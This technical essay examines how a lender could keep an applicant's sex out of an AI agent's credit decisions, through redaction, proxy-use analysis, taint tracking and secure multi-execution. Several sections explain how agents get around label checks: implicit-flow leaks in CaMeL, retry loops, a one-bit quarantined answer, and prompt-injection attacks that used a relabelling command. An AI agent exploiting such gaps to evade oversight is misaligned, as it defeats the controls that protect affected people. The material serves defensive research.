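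4. Repeat with a stronger predictor, ideally one at least as capable as the agent's own model.

The applicants whose sex is known might be those who filled in the optional title field, or volunteers. Either group may write differently from other applicants.

Redaction can remove nearly all of an attribute's influence when the redacted item is the only difference between applications. In a Japanese hiring test, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that women's résumés scored 0.139 points higher than men's and that removing names cut the gap by 0.135 points. The male and female versions were identical apart from the name. Real applications by women and men differ in many other ways, which may still reveal the applicant's sex after the name is removed.

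In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) tested redaction on 8,992 real letters for applicants to a US medical training program. They replaced names with placeholders and changed male words, such as "he" and "father", to their female counterparts. When they replaced only the names, a small language model trained to guess the applicant's sex was right 99.9% of the time. When they also changed the male words, its accuracy fell to 63.3%.

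Alexander and colleagues call this well above chance, but 69% of the letters were about men, so always answering "male" would have scored higher. In a similar case from *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), Claude guessed the race of social media users from their posts with 79% accuracy, but 79% of the users were White, and its guesses for other groups were close to chance.

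The letters still contained some information about sex, which the accuracy figure doesn't show. The predictor labeled 40% of the women's letters as female, compared with 26% of the men's, a gap that chance would rarely produce in a test set of about 900 letters. Accuracy can also rise when a predictor gets worse. When Alexander and colleagues masked more of the words that indicated sex, the accuracy of another model, Llama 2, rose from 61.2% to 69.0%, but its other scores were those of a program that always answers "male". Lenders should therefore report the success rate for each sex as well as overall accuracy.

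The split between training and test data also matters. Alexander and colleagues divided the letters at random, so if an applicant had several letters, some could have ended up in each set. The predictor could then have recognized the applicant instead of learning how letters about women differ from letters about men. Leininger and colleagues avoided this by keeping all résumés based on the same profile in the same set.

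A stronger predictor can change the result. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) removed users' explicit disclosures about themselves from their chat histories, then tested how well gender could be predicted from the remaining text. Always guessing the more common gender gave an F1 score of 0.52. A conventional machine-learning method scored 0.64, and Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from 2024, scored 0.76. A lender that used only the conventional method would have missed half of the language model's improvement over guessing. The language model needed about a quarter of a user's messages, on average, to settle on the right answer, so an agent that remembers more conversations is more likely to infer a customer's gender.

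### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a lender redacts 5,000 applications, trains its predictors on 4,000 of them and tests them on the remaining 1,000, which come from 600 men and 400 women. These numbers are invented:

| Predictor | Men identified | Women identified | Accuracy | Average of the rates for men and women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "man" | 600 of 600 | 0 of 400 | 60% | 50% |
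| Word counts | 420 of 600 | 200 of 400 | 62% | 60% |
| Language model | 480 of 600 | 280 of 400 | 76% | 75% |

The last column shows that the word-count predictor detected a real difference despite the redaction, even though it scored only two points above the base rate. The language model detected a much larger difference.

Suppose the lender improves the redaction until only one clue is left: 30 of the 400 women mention maternity leave. The best possible predictor would label those 30 as women and everyone else as men, for an accuracy of 63%. That is close enough to 60% to look like noise, but the agent could still identify all 30 women, including Bennett, with certainty.

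Failure to predict sex from the letter does not prove that the information is gone. The clues may be rare, or the agent's model may be better than the predictor at picking them up. The agent may also combine the letter with a bureau record that the predictor never received, and the applicants may change after the test.

A predictor trained on applicants' actual sex will also miss false stereotypes. If the agent's model wrongly associates apologetic letters with women, it may treat anyone who writes one as a woman and penalize them for it, even though such letters don't predict the writer's sex. The lender also can't rely on asking the model to guess an applicant's sex, because a model that gives no answer may still have made the association.

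Successfully predicting the attribute from an input does not prove discrimination. Leininger and colleagues point out that recoverable information is a precondition for bias, but that whether it changes any decision depends on the system that uses it.

### When a proxy is used

An input can reveal sex without affecting the decision, so a lender needs a definition of a proxy that covers both what an input reveals and whether it affects the decision. In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) proposed one based on the intermediate quantities that a program computes to reach its decision. A program has *proxy use* of a protected attribute if one of these quantities is both associated with the attribute and able to change the outcome.

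Suppose a bank knows applicants' zip codes, two of which are mostly White and two mostly Black. If the bank approves only applicants from the mostly White zip codes, it is using zip code as a proxy for race. If it approves applicants from one mostly White and one mostly Black zip code, it still uses zip code, but whether an applicant lives in an approved area is unrelated to race. This isn't proxy use, even though the bank could have worked out race from the same data.

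The bank could also hide what it is doing by approving the mostly White areas along with applicants from elsewhere who show little interest in a loan and would probably turn it down. Approval rates might then look fair, but the program would still contain a step that sorts people by race. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on a program's inputs and outputs can meet four reasonable requirements for proxy use, so their definition requires access to the program's code.

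Real proxies are imperfect, so they score both parts of the definition from 0 to 1. For an intermediate quantity *X* and a protected attribute *Z*, the association is

d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z).

*H* measures uncertainty, so H(Z|X) is the uncertainty about sex that remains once *X* is known. A score of 1 means *X* and sex can each be worked out exactly from the other, and 0 means they are unrelated. To measure influence, a tester repeatedly picks two people at random, gives the first person the second person's value of *X*, and records how often the first person's decision changes. The lender sets a threshold for each score, and a quantity that reaches both thresholds counts as proxy use.

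The association score runs in both directions because a one-way score would be high for nearly every model. With enough inputs, almost any attribute can be predicted from all of them together. But a two-way score is very low for rare clues. In the invented example, a mention of maternity leave identifies a woman with certainty, yet its association with sex is only about 0.04, because most women never mention it. Its influence can't exceed 0.06 even if it reverses the decision every time, because two random applicants seldom differ on it. A lender that set both thresholds at 0.1 would miss it. For rare clues, the lender should also check what share of the people with the clue are women.

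Proxy use is not always wrong, and Datta and colleagues leave it to people to judge when it is. In a companion paper, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), they suggest that using income and expenses in credit decisions could be acceptable because both bear directly on whether someone can repay.

Bennett's letter could lead the agent to at least two intermediate conclusions. It might estimate what she can repay, given that her income fell for five months and has since recovered. That estimate is somewhat associated with sex, but a lender can justify using it. The agent might also conclude that she will probably take more leave because she is a mother. The lender can't justify this proxy use, since US rules forbid assumptions about childbearing. Both conclusions come from the same sentence, so showing that the sentence influenced the decision doesn't show which conclusion the agent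 used.

Datta and colleagues' search method can isolate such conclusions in decision trees and linear formulas, where each intermediate quantity is a readable piece of code. In a language model, a conclusion about Bennett's future leave would be spread across a huge number of unlabeled calculations. The definition is easier to apply to what the agent writes down, though that leaves out any conclusions it doesn't write down. If the agent notes "income may be unstable" before deciding, a tester can swap in the note from another applicant's run and see whether the decision changes.

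### What the model already knows

Redaction changes the context but not the model's weights, the numbers set during training that store the associations the model learned from its training text. If that text often described people with career gaps as unreliable, the model may refuse Bennett because of a "five-month leave", even if the context contains no sign of her sex. The gender-blind car-insurance program had the same problem with engine power.

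This satisfies noninterference, because changing the title or the name would not change the refusal. Noninterference also does not ensure equal approval rates here, because Teuber and Beckert's proof does not apply when there are proxies.

Training that targets open prejudice may leave these associations in place. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback. They rated the adjectives that each model linked to African Americans for favorability, on a scale from −2 to 2. The average rose from 0.22 to 1.05 when the prompt mentioned race, but only from −1.15 to −1.03 when dialect alone indicated it. They trace the dialect prejudice to web text, including parodies of African American English, and argue that developers filter out only open racism.

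Feedback training can add to the problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that reward models, which rate a language model's answers during training, often give lower scores to text in African American English.

### What removal costs

Removing a proxy can make decisions less accurate. Datta and colleagues built a tool that rewrites a model to remove forbidden uses of a proxy, and found that accuracy fell more when the proxy had more influence on the decision. A lender might accept the loss of accuracy from removing an applicant's hobby but not from removing their income.

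Redaction can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. If the lender deletes the maternity leave from Bennett's letter, the drop in income is left unexplained, which could look worse than the truth. Alexander and colleagues similarly warn that removing every sign of gender from recommendation letters would also hide applicants' strengths and important experiences.

Gaps in the text can disrupt the model too. In the Japanese study, GPT-4o refused 42% of requests when a placeholder replaced the candidate's name. Using a plausible default value instead might avoid this. Rewriting a letter in standard English would hide the writer's dialect, but a model would probably do the rewriting, and it could change the meaning or add its own telltale word choices.

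For Bennett, the lender could replace "maternity leave" with "a leave that has ended". This keeps the fact that explains her income, although the five months may still hint at her sex. Nobody can write such a replacement for every revealing phrase in every letter. A lender that wants a guarantee should therefore treat the whole letter as carrying the applicant's sex, including the many sentences unrelated to it.

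## Tracking labels through the agent's steps

A lender that treats Laura Bennett's whole letter as information about her sex needs to follow the letter through everything the agent does with it. Taint tracking does this while the agent runs. The program attaches a label to data at its source, copies the label to anything computed from that data, and checks for it at the sink, here the decision.

Early tools for tracking labels already exist. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes experimental support in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, and in the company's framework for building agents. A lender could use the same tools with its own labels.

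### How FIDES carries a label

FIDES, the Microsoft agent designed to resist prompt injection, requires its labels to form a lattice. This means that some labels are more restrictive than others, and that a rule called the join combines any two labels into one. With just two labels, "public" and "secret", the join is "secret" if either input is secret. A lender could use sets of protected attributes instead:

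{sex} ⊔ {age} = {sex, age}

The symbol ⊔ stands for the join. Joining can add an attribute to a label but never remove one.

In the basic version that Costa and colleagues describe, the program handles labels at four points:

1. When a tool returns data, it attaches a label to the whole result or to each field.
2. The program adds the result to the context and joins its label to the context's label.
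3. When the model produces an output, the output gets the context's label, whatever the output says.
4. Before running a tool call, a policy engine checks the labels on the call and stops it if they break the policy. If the call goes ahead, its result gets the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and any stored data that the tool read.

Suppose the lender gives the label "may carry sex" to Bennett's title, first name, letter and stored summary, and to the name in her bureau record:

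| Step | Label afterwards |
|---|---|
| The program loads its instructions | none |
| It adds the form, with "Ms." and "Laura" | may carry sex |
| It adds the letter and the stored summary | may carry sex |
| The model requests the bureau record | may carry sex |
| The bureau replies | may carry sex |
| The model outputs "approve" or "refuse" | may carry sex |

The policy engine then blocks the decision. It would block the decision on every other applicant too, since every form has a first name.

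FIDES normally checks tool calls and treats the model's final answer as harmless, so a lender whose agent gives its decision as a final answer would have to add a check there. A check can also miss a problem when a single tool call both reads data and acts on it. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider. A check of the existing labels finds nothing wrong, because the ledger's label is added only during the call. Before checking, the paper's system adds the label that the tool is expected to bring in. A lending tool that fetches a bureau record and files a decision in one call would need the same treatment.

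### Why tracking cannot show that a model ignored an input

The rule for labeling model outputs limits what tracking can prove. In ordinary code, a tracker can determine that a line adding salary to savings does not use the title field. But a language model computes each token from the whole context, and the tracker cannot determine which parts affected the result. The only sound rule, meaning one that never misses a real flow, is to label every output of a model that received a labeled input.

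If the decision has no label, the model never received the labeled data, so the data could not have shaped its answer. When there is a label, the lender can't tell whether the data mattered, because an agent that ignored "Ms." would produce the same labels as one that refused Bennett because of it.

Tracking can therefore support the claim that sex was absent from the input across every tool call and note. It can't support the claim that sex was present but unused, which is the claim US credit rules invite. Teuber and Beckert could prove that claim about religion in the German wage-tax program because a tool can analyze what each line does with its inputs.

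The tracker can miss a sensitive attribute's influence if the lender doesn't label every input that reveals it. If the lender labels the title but forgets an email address containing "laura", the tracker will clear decisions by a model that read the address. It will also clear a refusal based on a "five-month leave" if the lender did not label that phrase.

### Hiding data from the model that decides

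FIDES can use variables to keep labels out of the context. When a tool result has a more restrictive label than the context, the program stores the value in its own memory and shows the model only a name for it, such as #letter_0. The model can pass that name to another tool, and the program fills in the value when the tool runs. If the bureau's reply has a separate label for each field, the model can read the payment history while the applicant's name stays hidden in a variable.

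In one test by Costa and colleagues, the agent had to change a bank customer's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The program had hidden the transactions' subject lines, which an attacker could have written, and left the amounts and dates visible. The model judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without opening the hidden fields, so the policy engine allowed the change. A loan decision based only on visible income and late payments would pass in the same way.

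If the agent looks up Bennett's bureau record by her hidden name, the whole reply inherits the name's label, even though her account balances carry no information about her sex. Looking her up by Social Security number avoids this.

The letter is harder, because it contains the reason for the drop in her income. For such cases, FIDES offers a second, quarantined model that can read hidden variables but can't call tools. The main model sends it a question and a required output format, such as yes or no, and the software allows only tokens that fit the format. The answer goes into a new variable that keeps the letter's label and also records the answer's type. Once the main model opens that variable, its context has the label again.

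FIDES makes an exception for yes-or-no answers, so a policy may let an action depend on one even if it is labeled. This is sensible against prompt injection, since an attacker who controls one bit can't write an instruction with it. But one bit is enough to reveal which of two titles is on the form. Even the answer to a question about something else can reveal the applicant's sex. If the main model asks whether the applicant's income is stable, the quarantined model may answer no because it read "maternity leave".

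The decision is also a single bit. An agent could hide the entire application in a variable, ask the quarantined model whether to approve it, and pass on the answer. A policy that accepts labeled yes-or-no answers would accept this one, even though the quarantined model had read the entire application. Costa and colleagues did not use enforced output formats in their main tests, so their results are not evidence for or against the exception.

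APPA has a similar feature, in which a temporary copy of the agent reads the restricted data and returns one answer from a fixed list, while the original agent's context stays unlabeled. Kravchenko and colleagues point out that a manipulated copy can still pick a wrong answer from the list, and they let whoever runs the system decide whether to trust it. A lender using this feature would have less to test. If the only labeled information reaching the main model is the answer to "has the applicant's income recovered?", testers can concentrate on whether that answer changes with the applicant's sex.

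### Explicit and implicit flows

Information can travel through an agent in two ways. In an explicit flow, a step copies or transforms the data, such as when a model summarizes a letter. In an implicit flow, the data affects which step the agent takes next, such as when the agent asks only women for another payslip.

Costa and colleagues prove that their tracking loop satisfies explicit secrecy, a property that covers only explicit flows. It requires that if the sequence of steps the agent followed in a run is applied to different secret data, with the public data unchanged, everything the sequence writes to public places stays the same. The property can hold even if the different secret data would have led the agent to follow another sequence.

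That omission makes explicit secrecy inadequate for verifying a lending decision. Suppose the agent has one tool that writes "approved" in the lender's records and another that writes "refused". It calls the first for every "Mr." and the second for every "Ms.". Each tool writes the same word no matter who applied, so the agent satisfies explicit secrecy even though the applicant's title determines every decision.

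Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property because noninterference would in effect stop an agent from writing anything public after reading anything secret. That would severely limit an email assistant, but a lender might want this restriction, with no decision allowed once the agent has read a labeled field. A lender can get closer to it through its choice of policy. One of FIDES's policies checks only the labels on a tool's arguments, and would allow a call to the "refused" tool if that tool takes no arguments. Its policy against injected instructions also checks the label on the choice of tool, so it is the better model for a lender.

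The proof has another gap because it treats the model as a deterministic function. A sampled model can give different outputs for the same input, so the lender would need a theorem about probabilities.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) also moves away from noninterference, which it calls too strong for useful agents. It instead compares each agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan but whose model never obeys instructions hidden in what it reads. An agent passes if it leaks only what the reference agent would also leak. This works when the danger comes from an attacker. But a model that associates mothers with unreliable earnings can refuse Bennett without any hidden instruction. The reference agent would refuse her too, so the comparison would not detect the bias.

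### Label creep and memory

Because joins never remove anything, labels tend to spread to data that did not use the labeled input, a problem called label creep. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that when a label on the context blocks an action, reading more data cannot unblock it. Someone has to approve the action, or a trusted component has to transform the data.

The harm from label creep can be measured. Three research teams have compared how many tasks agents complete with label checks off and on in AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks that Costa and colleagues used. One team, Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, tested its own agent, which writes a complete plan before it runs any tool. Another, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, reran an existing system called CaMeL.

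| Agent and tasks | Source | Checks off | Checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, banking | Costa and colleagues | 98.8% | 37.5% |
| FIDES, banking | Costa and colleagues | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| CaMeL with GPT-5.2, banking | Garby and colleagues | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| SPA, all of AgentDojo | Girrens and Wang | 53.0% | 29.0% |

The teams used different models and tasks, so only the drop within each row is meaningful. Many of the failures were the intended behavior, since some tasks ask the agent to act on a file it has no reason to trust. For a lender, similar failures would be applications that the agent can't decide. Passing them to an underwriter doesn't settle whether a sensitive attribute influenced the decision, because the underwriter can also read "Ms."

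*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis* (2024) tries to reduce label creep by passing on only the labels of inputs that influenced the output. This requires working out which inputs those were, for instance by rerunning the model without some of them.

Labels are easily lost when an agent saves results to memory. The agent summarized Bennett's earlier conversation in a session that has since ended. If the program saved that summary as plain text, without its label, the next session would treat "she asked about deferring two card payments" as clean. SPA stores each result with its label and restores both when a later request needs them. The model that plans the work sees only a description of each stored item. In Girrens and Wang's tests where a later request depended on an earlier result, the agent retrieved that result 95.4% of the time with label checks off and 89.9% with them on.

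The lender would still have to control the descriptions, since one that read "call about maternity leave" would reveal what the label protects. Labels can also spread through notes that the agent keeps from one applicant to the next. If the agent writes "people with career gaps often ask for deferrals" after reading labeled letters, the note gets the label too. Any later applicant's run that loads the note then starts with a labeled context, and the policy engine blocks the decision.

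### Leaks in CaMeL

SPA also tracks implicit flows. If its plan includes the step "if the letter mentions a leave, ask for a payslip", the request for the payslip gets the letter's label. Tracking these flows is easy to get wrong. For example, Garby and colleagues found two leaks in CaMeL, where a model writes a program for the task before receiving any untrusted data, and an interpreter tracks labels as the program runs.

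The interpreter raises a variable's label only on the branch that the program takes. In a lending version of the leak, *x* and *y* are two ordinary variables, and only the title has a label:

| Line of the program | Title is "Ms." | Title is "Mr." |
|---|---|---|
| Set x and y to true | no labels | no labels |
| If the title is "Ms.", set x to false | x is false, labeled | skipped, x stays true |
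| If x is true, set y to false | skipped, y stays true | y is false |
| If y is true, refuse; otherwise approve | refuse | approve |

At the end, *y* is true exactly when the applicant is a "Ms.", but it has no label in either column, so the policy engine allows the decision. The leak comes from the third line, which the program skips for women. The tracker can't label an assignment that never ran, even though skipping it reveals the title.

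The other leak comes from outside the interpreter. When the policy blocks an attempt, an ordinary, untracked loop starts another one. Whether the policy blocked the first attempt can depend on secret data, so each round can reveal one more bit, and enough rounds can reveal all of it. In a lender's agent, a single round could let an applicant's sex influence the decision. If the policy blocks the first plan only for women, only their applications go through the second plan, which may be stricter.

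Garby and colleagues also noticed that inserting an untrusted value into a piece of text made CaMeL treat the value as trusted. Agents build their prompts by inserting values into text, so a lender should test for this fault.

### A theorem about agents that sample

To rule out such faults, Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Its interpreter labels every value, the conversation with the model and the program's current branch. The programmer can start a separate conversation for labeled data and discard it afterwards, which serves the same purpose as a quarantined model. The researchers proved a noninterference theorem for the language and verified the proof with the Lean proof checker. The theorem applies to every program in the language, including code that a model writes during the run, and covers models that sample their outputs.

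Take two runs whose inputs differ only in labeled data, such as the title. Let μ(d) and ν(d) be the probabilities of each unlabeled result *d* in the two cases. Either set of probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the chance that the run never produces a result. The theorem says that a single set of probabilities ω exists, adding up to at most 1, such that for every *d*

μ(d) ≤ ω(d) and ν(d) ≤ ω(d).

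If both runs always finish, μ and ν each add up to 1. Both must then equal ω, so the two applicants have the same chance of approval. This is the probabilistic form of noninterference.

Runs that do not finish weaken the result, and for this reason the theorem is called termination-insensitive. Suppose the agent treats applicants who differ only in title like this:

| | Approved | Refused | No result |
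|---|---|---|---|
| "Mr." | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| "Ms." | 50% | 40% | 10% |

The theorem allows this, because ω can be 60% and 40%. Every run that gives a "Ms." no result would have been an approval for a "Mr.". Garby and colleagues prove that the statistical distance between the two sets of results is at most the average of the two "no result" rates. In this example the limit is 5 percentage points, and the agent reaches it. An agent that never gives a "Ms." any answer would also satisfy the theorem.

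LLMbda's interpreter halts a program that tries to add a message to an unlabeled conversation from inside a labeled branch. This prevents the untaken-branch leak, but whether the program halts can depend on the title. Security researchers usually tolerate a leak of one bit per run, which matters little when the secret is a long password, but one bit is enough to distinguish "Ms." from "Mr.". A lender relying on this theorem should count a stopped run as a third outcome, alongside approval and refusal, and check whether runs stop at different rates for women and men.

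The theorem does not remove the main limitation, because it guarantees nothing about labeled results. If the model read "Ms." before it decided, the decision has the label and may depend on the title in any way. The theorem also assumes that the developer labeled every source correctly and put a check in front of every sink.

LLMbda performed well in practice. Garby and colleagues wrote an agent in it and ran the agent three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With GPT-5.2 and no attacks, the agent completed 75% of the runs with its checks always on, twice CaMeL's rate with checks on. Across three models, attackers succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the task was to make whatever payment a text file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file.

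The two attacks succeeded because the agent could use a command that relabels untrusted data as trusted. Without this command, the attacks failed, but the agent completed fewer tasks. A second theorem shows that the command can't release secrets, since it changes only the part of a label that concerns trust. A lender should mark sex as a secret so that no program written by the model can use the command to clear that label from a decision.

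### What the tests covered

The tests of FIDES, CaMeL, LLMbda and SPA all concern prompt injection. Microsoft says its tools are meant to guard against prompt injection and data leaks. Success on those tests shows that the label checks work as software and that agents can still finish many tasks. The tests don't measure how many loan applications an agent could decide with every trace of the applicant's sex hidden, or how accurate those decisions would be.

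Two projects come closer to protected attributes. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) proposes that databases enforce rules about how data may flow, and lists the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main US law against credit discrimination, as a use. Its experiment, however, tested a different rule, which dropped any result that drew on too few records, and measured how much that rule slowed database queries.

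APPA's tests include a task called "blind-promotion" that redacts gender, ethnicity and age. Kravchenko and colleagues report no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs across all their tests. This count does not measure whether a candidate's gender affected a promotion through a clue that the redaction left behind. No published test of a label-tracking system appears to have measured that.

### Reconstructing flows from logs

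A lender that did not label its data in advance can look for data flows after the run. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which reads the log of a finished run, including the model's written reasoning, tool calls and everything the agent stored or retrieved. It then builds a graph of where each piece of data went. The graph persists between sessions, so NeuroTaint can connect a report written on Thursday to a document the agent saved on Monday.

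For each sensitive tool call, NeuroTaint first checks whether the call contains a marker string planted in the source, shares wording with the source, or is similar to it in meaning. If it finds no match, it gives a language model the agent's history with the source replaced by neutral text and asks whether the agent would still have made the call.

Only that last question is useful for a loan decision. The word "refuse" contains no trace of Bennett's letter, so comparing the texts won't reveal any influence. The judging model has to predict what the agent would have done, and Cai and colleagues warn that the confidence score it reports is not a calibrated probability. A yes-or-no question is also poor at detecting small influences. If "Ms." lowers the chance of approval from 65% to 60%, "the agent would have done the same anyway" is usually the right answer, even though the title has an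 effect.

Cai and colleagues built 400 test scenarios on 20 agent frameworks. Data from an untrusted source influenced the sensitive action in half of them. They ran each scenario five times and took the majority verdict:

| | NeuroTaint | FIDES-style baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Real flows found, of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms, of 200 | 16 | 106 |
| Precision (share of alarms that were right) | 0.921 | 0.505 |
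| Recall (share of real flows found) | 0.935 | 0.540 |
| F1 (combines precision and recall) | 0.928 | 0.522 |

The baseline's false alarms are another form of label creep, because it treats any path from source to sink as a sign of influence. Its misses are weaker evidence about FIDES, because a tracker that fully applied the rule of labeling everything a model outputs after a labeled input would label every later call in the same session and would not miss a flow within it.

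NeuroTaint missed 13 flows. In ten of them, repeated paraphrasing or a delay in memory had weakened the trace. The other three were among the 40 scenarios that tested implicit flows, where the source changed the agent's choice without leaving any text behind. NeuroTaint did worst on Mem0, a memory system for agents, where it found 7 of 10 flows. Most of its false alarms came from outputs that shared a topic with the source or that the model could have written from general knowledge.

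These results come from a small agent model, GPT-4.1 mini. When Cai and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, recall fell to 0.547, partly because the stronger model ignored the planted instructions, which left no flow to find. The figure therefore doesn't isolate how well NeuroTaint detects flows in a stronger model's logs.

The precision would also be much lower at a lender where influence is rare. Suppose sex affected 200 of 10,000 decisions and NeuroTaint made errors at the same rates as in the test. It would find 187 of the 200 and raise false alarms on 784 (8%) of the other 9,800. Only 187 of its 971 alarms, or 19%, would be correct. An auditor could still use the alarms to choose which files to examine first.

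When a sound tracker finds no label on a decision, it follows from the tracker's rules that sex did not affect the decision, provided that the lender labeled the right data and the tracker has no faults. A finding of no flow from NeuroTaint is also evidence, but its reliability depends on an error rate measured on other agents doing other tasks. Even at that rate, NeuroTaint would miss about 1 in 15 of the decisions that sex did affect, and Bennett's could be one of them.

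## Running the agent without the attribute

Once a model has read "Ms.", label tracking can't show that the title didn't influence its decision, so the lender may prefer to use the decision from a run that never receives the title. Secure multi-execution, a general method for this from security research, runs several copies of a program and controls what each copy can read and write. *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution* (Devriese and Piessens, 2010) introduced it to stop scripts on web pages from leaking private data.

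### The algorithm

Every input and output has a level. In the lending agent, the title and the greeting to the customer have the level "sex", and everything else, including the decision, is unrestricted. The system runs a blind copy of the agent for the unrestricted level and a full copy for the level "sex". It intercepts every read and write and applies four rules:

1. If a copy tries to write an output, the system carries out the write only when the output's level is the same as the copy's. Otherwise it skips the write and the copy continues.
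2. If a copy tries to read an input that its level does not permit, it receives a fixed default value.
3. If a copy reads an input at its own level, it receives the real value, which the system stores.
4. If a copy reads an input from a lower level, it waits until the lower copy has read that input, then reuses the stored value.

Devriese and Piessens give the example of a webmail script that copies the text of an email into the address of an image, so that the image's server receives the text. Under secure multi-execution, the low copy of the script requests the image with the value "undefined" in place of the text. The high copy has the real text but can't send the request.

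For Laura Bennett's application, the two copies would behave like this:

| Step | Blind copy | Full copy |
|---|---|---|
| Read the title | receives the default | receives "Ms." |
| Request the bureau record | sends the request | waits, then reuses the reply |
| Output "approve" or "refuse" | the lender acts on it | the system discards it |
| Greet the customer | the system discards it | "Dear Ms. Bennett" |

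### Why the guarantees hold

Let *g* be the title, *u* all the other inputs, *P* the agent and g0 the default. The decision that the lender acts on is

D(g, u) = P(g0, u).

The right-hand side does not contain *g*, so the title can't affect the decision, however biased the agent is. If *P* already satisfied noninterference, then P(g0, u) = P(g, u), so the decision is unchanged. The full copy receives every real input, so its outputs are also unchanged. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld call this second property transparency in *Secure Multi-Execution*.

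Devriese and Piessens prove both properties for a small deterministic language, the second only for runs that finish. They see no fundamental obstacle to covering random programs but leave the proof to others. For a single blind decision, the step is short. As long as the random draws do not depend on the title,

Pr[D(g, u) = d] = Pr[P(g0, u) = d],

which again does not contain *g*. The first property also covers timing and runs that never finish, provided the low copy always goes first. LLMbda's theorem allowed an agent to give women no answer more often than men, and a blind run rules that out for the title.

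Secure multi-execution changes what a discriminatory agent does rather than rejecting the agent. An agent that approves every "Mr." and refuses every "Ms." will approve everyone if the default is "Mr." and refuse everyone if it is "Ms.". The guarantee covers only the inputs that the lender replaces, so if a blind run still contains the name "Laura", the agent may treat the applicant as a woman.

The lender can do all of this without the model's weights. Devriese and Piessens added their method to Mozilla's JavaScript engine by starting several instances and rewriting the input and output functions, without changing the engine's internals. In an agent, the lender's own program builds the context and runs the tools, so it can apply the same rules around a rented model. But the lender has to know everything that reaches the model. If the provider adds a stored customer profile to each request,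 the run may no longer be blind.

### How many copies the lender needs

Each combination of protected attributes is generally a separate level with its own copy. Four attributes give 2^4 = 16 copies, and the seven attributes listed earlier for US credit law give 128. In Devriese and Piessens's tests with two levels, running the copies one after the other generally at least doubled the running time. Running them in parallel on a dual-core computer increased running time by 2% to 25% and memory use by 50% to 100%. Each additional copy of an agent requires another set of model calls.

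Variants that need less computation still rest on the same idea. *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020) describes multi-execution as the basis of all known techniques that secure a program without raising false alarms. One variant, faceted values, runs the program once but stores two versions of any value that depends on the secret, and computes twice only where the versions differ. This saves a lot of computation in ordinary code that rarely touches the secret. It would save less in an agent, because once the title is in the context, every later model call has two versions of its input.

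The lender can skip most of the copies because nobody would use their outputs. To make one decision, it needs one blind run with all seven attributes replaced at once. It would need another copy only for an output that is allowed to use some of the attributes, such as a greeting that includes the applicant's title.

That second copy should not be a full agent, because it would make its own decision about Bennett and might write her a refusal letter when the blind run had approved her. The lender can instead pass the blind decision to a few lines of ordinary code that insert the title into a standard letter. The loan's amount and interest rate should also come from the blind run, because they are part of the decision.

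### What can break the separation

The simplest failure is shared memory. If a full run saves the note "may take more leave" and the next blind run loads it, the attribute can influence the blind run through the note. Devriese and Piessens met a similar problem with the structure that browsers use to represent a web page, and preferred to give each copy of the program its own version. A lender would need a separate memory that only blind runs can write to. Caches need the same separation, because a program might store an assessment of Bennett's income under her customer number during a full run, then reuse it in the blind one.

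Tools can also return the person's name when they look her up again, so the lender has to redact every reply. But if the lender replaces her name with a default, a web search for that name will find somebody else. The blind run therefore needs an identifier that lets the tool look her up without revealing anything about her to the model.

Running two copies can repeat actions in the outside world. In a browser, a script that displays "Are you sure?" would display it twice. Rule 4 prevents this by having the full copy reuse the answer that the blind copy obtained. The lender should handle requests to the credit bureau the same way, so that only one inquiry appears on Bennett's record. However, if the full copy requests a payslip that the blind copy never did, it will wait forever. The lender needs a way to stop the full copy without affecting the blind one.

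The full copy can change the blind copy's outcome by delaying it. Suppose the two copies share a two-minute limit and the full copy writes more about applicants called "Ms." If the full copy uses up the shared time, the blind copy will time out more often for women. Devriese and Piessens require that a low copy (here, the blind one) never wait for a high copy (the full one). The easiest way to follow this rule is to finish the blind run first.

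### Other customers' requests

Even a blind run on its own can depend on something outside the application. Servers process requests in batches, and when the batch size changes, the programs that do a model's arithmetic, called kernels, may add numbers in a different order. The order can change the rounding. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) illustrates this with a sum. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20 gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

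The lab sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the lab used batch-invariant kernels, which always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. In a speed test with a smaller model, these kernels increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

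This variation need not violate noninterference. If the other requests have nothing to do with Bennett's sex, they act like further random draws, and the equation for probabilities still holds. The full copy of her own application is an exception if it runs at the same time as the blind copy on the same server, because its length may depend on her title and that could change the batch. The effect would probably be tiny, but running the blind copy first removes it.

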